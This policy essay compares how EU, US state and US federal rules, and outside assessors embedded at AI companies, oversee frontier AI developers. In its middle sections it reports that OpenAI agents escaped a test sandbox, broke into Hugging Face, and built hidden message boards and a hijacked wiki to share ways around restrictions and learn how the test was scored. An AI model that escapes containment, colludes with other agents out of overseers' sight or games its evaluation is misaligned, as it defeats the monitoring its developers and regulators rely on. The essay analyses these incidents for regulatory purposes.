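In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for example about how much compute a company used or how a model performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

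The complaint that providers assess themselves is accurate about how the process starts. A provider calculates its own training compute, chooses its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report that the AI Office reads. The Code of Practice generally requires external evaluators too, but the provider usually selects them. The threat of a fine for misleading information deters providers only if the Commission has a reasonable chance of discovering that the information is misleading.

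Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could earn an extra €60 million by overstating how well its safeguards work and releasing a model a month early. The maximum fine is €300 million. If the company expected a 10% chance of being fined the maximum, the expected fine would be €30 million, half of the gain. The chance would have to exceed 20% for the fine alone to make honesty more profitable. The calculation exaggerates the temptation, because most companies also care about their reputation and the law, but it explains why the letter calls for checks as well as penalties.

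The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. An official told Soares that the AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while it monitors the market and listens to concerns from national regulators and the public. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. The Commission could fairly reply that Article 92 already lets it verify what companies say. The AI Office could start checking test results now without any change in the law, so the disagreement is mostly about staff and willingness. It could begin by rerunning a few tests from each company's latest model report, which would take much less work than assessing every model from scratch.

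### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of these arrangements began in July 2026, three weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment with limited internet access. According to the German broadcaster DW, the models used a lot of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to help them with the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and reports that OpenAI did not notice it for days.

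Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Copies of the model that should have worked separately had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. OpenAI found the board, reset it and fixed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

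The number of agents matters for risk assessment. If one isolated agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, a tester might reasonably consider the environment secure. But the chance that at least one of 1,200 such agents would find it is about 70%, and if they shared a message board, all the others could then use the same route. An assessment based on a single copy's behavior would miss most of this risk.

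Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials, improved its alerts and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

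EU officials learned about OpenAI's role from OpenAI. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, had each informed them before going public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The companies deserve credit for telling the Commission early, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* objects that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. METR's investigation has since added an outside account, though it too needed OpenAI's cooperation.

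### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Under the Code of Practice, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. The company must explain what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved, what caused the incident and what it has done in response. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

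Küsters argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty altogether, although such an incident would seem to fall under the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on sale. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

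There are two good replies. The DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, providers should also report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that the legislature did not want to exclude all laboratory incidents.

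The argument from Sol is stronger, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. But the argument works only because OpenAI happened to use a released model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Küsters would probably be right. The most dangerous incidents may well involve unreleased models, since companies test new abilities before they sell them. He notes that aviation's independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones. In the short term, he wants the Commission to use the Code or its guidance to clarify how companies should report incidents from testing before release. That would help, although only the legislature could remove the exemption in Article 2(8).

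In a second OpenAI case, outside researchers found that the company's agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. It later sent the Commission an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

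Nothing was stolen from the wiki, and nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm. The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, so misbehaviour without harm has no obvious deadline, as TNW notes. A near miss like this can be as informative as an accident. The agents had found a way to communicate that none of the monitoring caught, and a developer that learned of it promptly could have checked its own systems for the same problem.

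The deadlines also start only when the provider knows that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices an attack within an hour. The AI Office could reduce this advantage by asking after each incident why the company didn't find out sooner, and by treating weak monitoring as a possible breach in itself.

The problem also occurs in government testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten test runs where agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Government evaluators will need secure test environments too, and so will the AI Office if it begins to test models itself.

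### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claim.

A lawsuit has some advantages over the EU's approach in a case like this. Whether OpenAI took enough care does not depend on whether it had released the model. American courts can also require a company to hand over internal documents and its employees to testify under oath. But a case can take years, and it begins only after something has gone wrong.

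OpenAI's risk assessments could become important evidence. If staff had warned that agents might escape, the warning would support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. If nobody had considered an escape, the state could argue that the assessment was poor. Either way, companies may become more careful about what they write down. That would be unfortunate, because regulators and outside reviewers most need to see frank internal assessments. Legislators could reduce this danger by making a missing or dishonest assessment more costly to a company than an honest one that identified a problem.

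### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also makes parts of the voluntary frameworks compulsory. It has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
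|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same companies |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Information about their safety protocols |
| When they must report a serious incident to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
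| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework as well as for failing to publish one. This makes a company's commitments legally binding without requiring legislators to decide what they should be. It also means a company can reduce its legal exposure by committing to less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the compliance framework the company published for SB 53, so California may not enforce the document that interests researchers most.

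SB 53 covers some matters that are difficult to address under the EU rules. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover harms such as bias in recruitment.

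The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack might fit this category, but OpenAI could argue that the agents did not deceive anyone or that they were in a hacking test at the time. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act that found neither law requires companies to report near misses.

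The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes' income. A company could commit several violations at once, and a public case would hurt its reputation more than its finances. Still, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue gives the Commission much more bargaining power. The American laws mainly provide information that journalists, investors and other regulators can use.

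### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord is not limited to machines that outperform people.

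On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Meta agreed even though it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

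Companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone knows the minimum standards, so an auditor might have the wrong skills or spend the first weeks checking procedures that the standards later replace. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets accounting standards, and auditors who approve false accounts can lose their licence. AI auditing has no comparable profession yet. The accord could help to create one if the standards specify what auditors must see, whom they report to and what happens when they find a failure. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm to confirm that it has a safety team.

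### Other countries

Outside the EU and the United States, governments have written a great deal about general-purpose AI but rarely bind its developers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. The US administration opposes international regulation, so such a body might begin without authority over the United States, where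 many of the leading developers are based.

### Assessors inside the companies

While governments were working out their rules, Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI followed with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with an evaluation by experts the Commission appoints.

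| | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | The Commission's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Whatever the Commission specifies, up to an employee's access |
| Basis | An agreement with the company | An agreement with the company | A legal power, with fines for refusal |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | They report to the Commission and must keep business secrets |
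| Power to require changes | None | None | The Commission can issue orders |

Anthropic gives METR broader access and has given up the right to veto METR's reports, which it still had over the October review. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different skills, so one may notice what another missed. But an assessor with a fixed scope may see signs of a problem just outside it and have no right to investigate. OpenAI's right to request delays could also matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people have been using the model for two months.

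Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Their access is similar, but they have less authority. A bank cannot choose its examiner or refuse to admit one, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR needs an agreement with the company it examines and depends on a continuing relationship with that company for future work. An assessor in that position may hesitate to publish a damaging finding, even if nobody asks it to hold back. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that it does not hesitate much.

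Publication is the main protection against that pressure, but redactions limit it. Readers cannot check METR's conclusion that the monitoring was weaker than it looked if the examples behind it are redacted. The Commission could probably obtain those examples, because Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. Requesting the unredacted reports would let its small staff benefit from months of work inside the companies.

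The two kinds of check may also compete for the same people. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, its procedural rules require it to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire now all have agreements with OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience with the most advanced models. The rule does not disqualify them automatically, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it would have to train its own evaluators or rely on people who have never had inside access to such a model.
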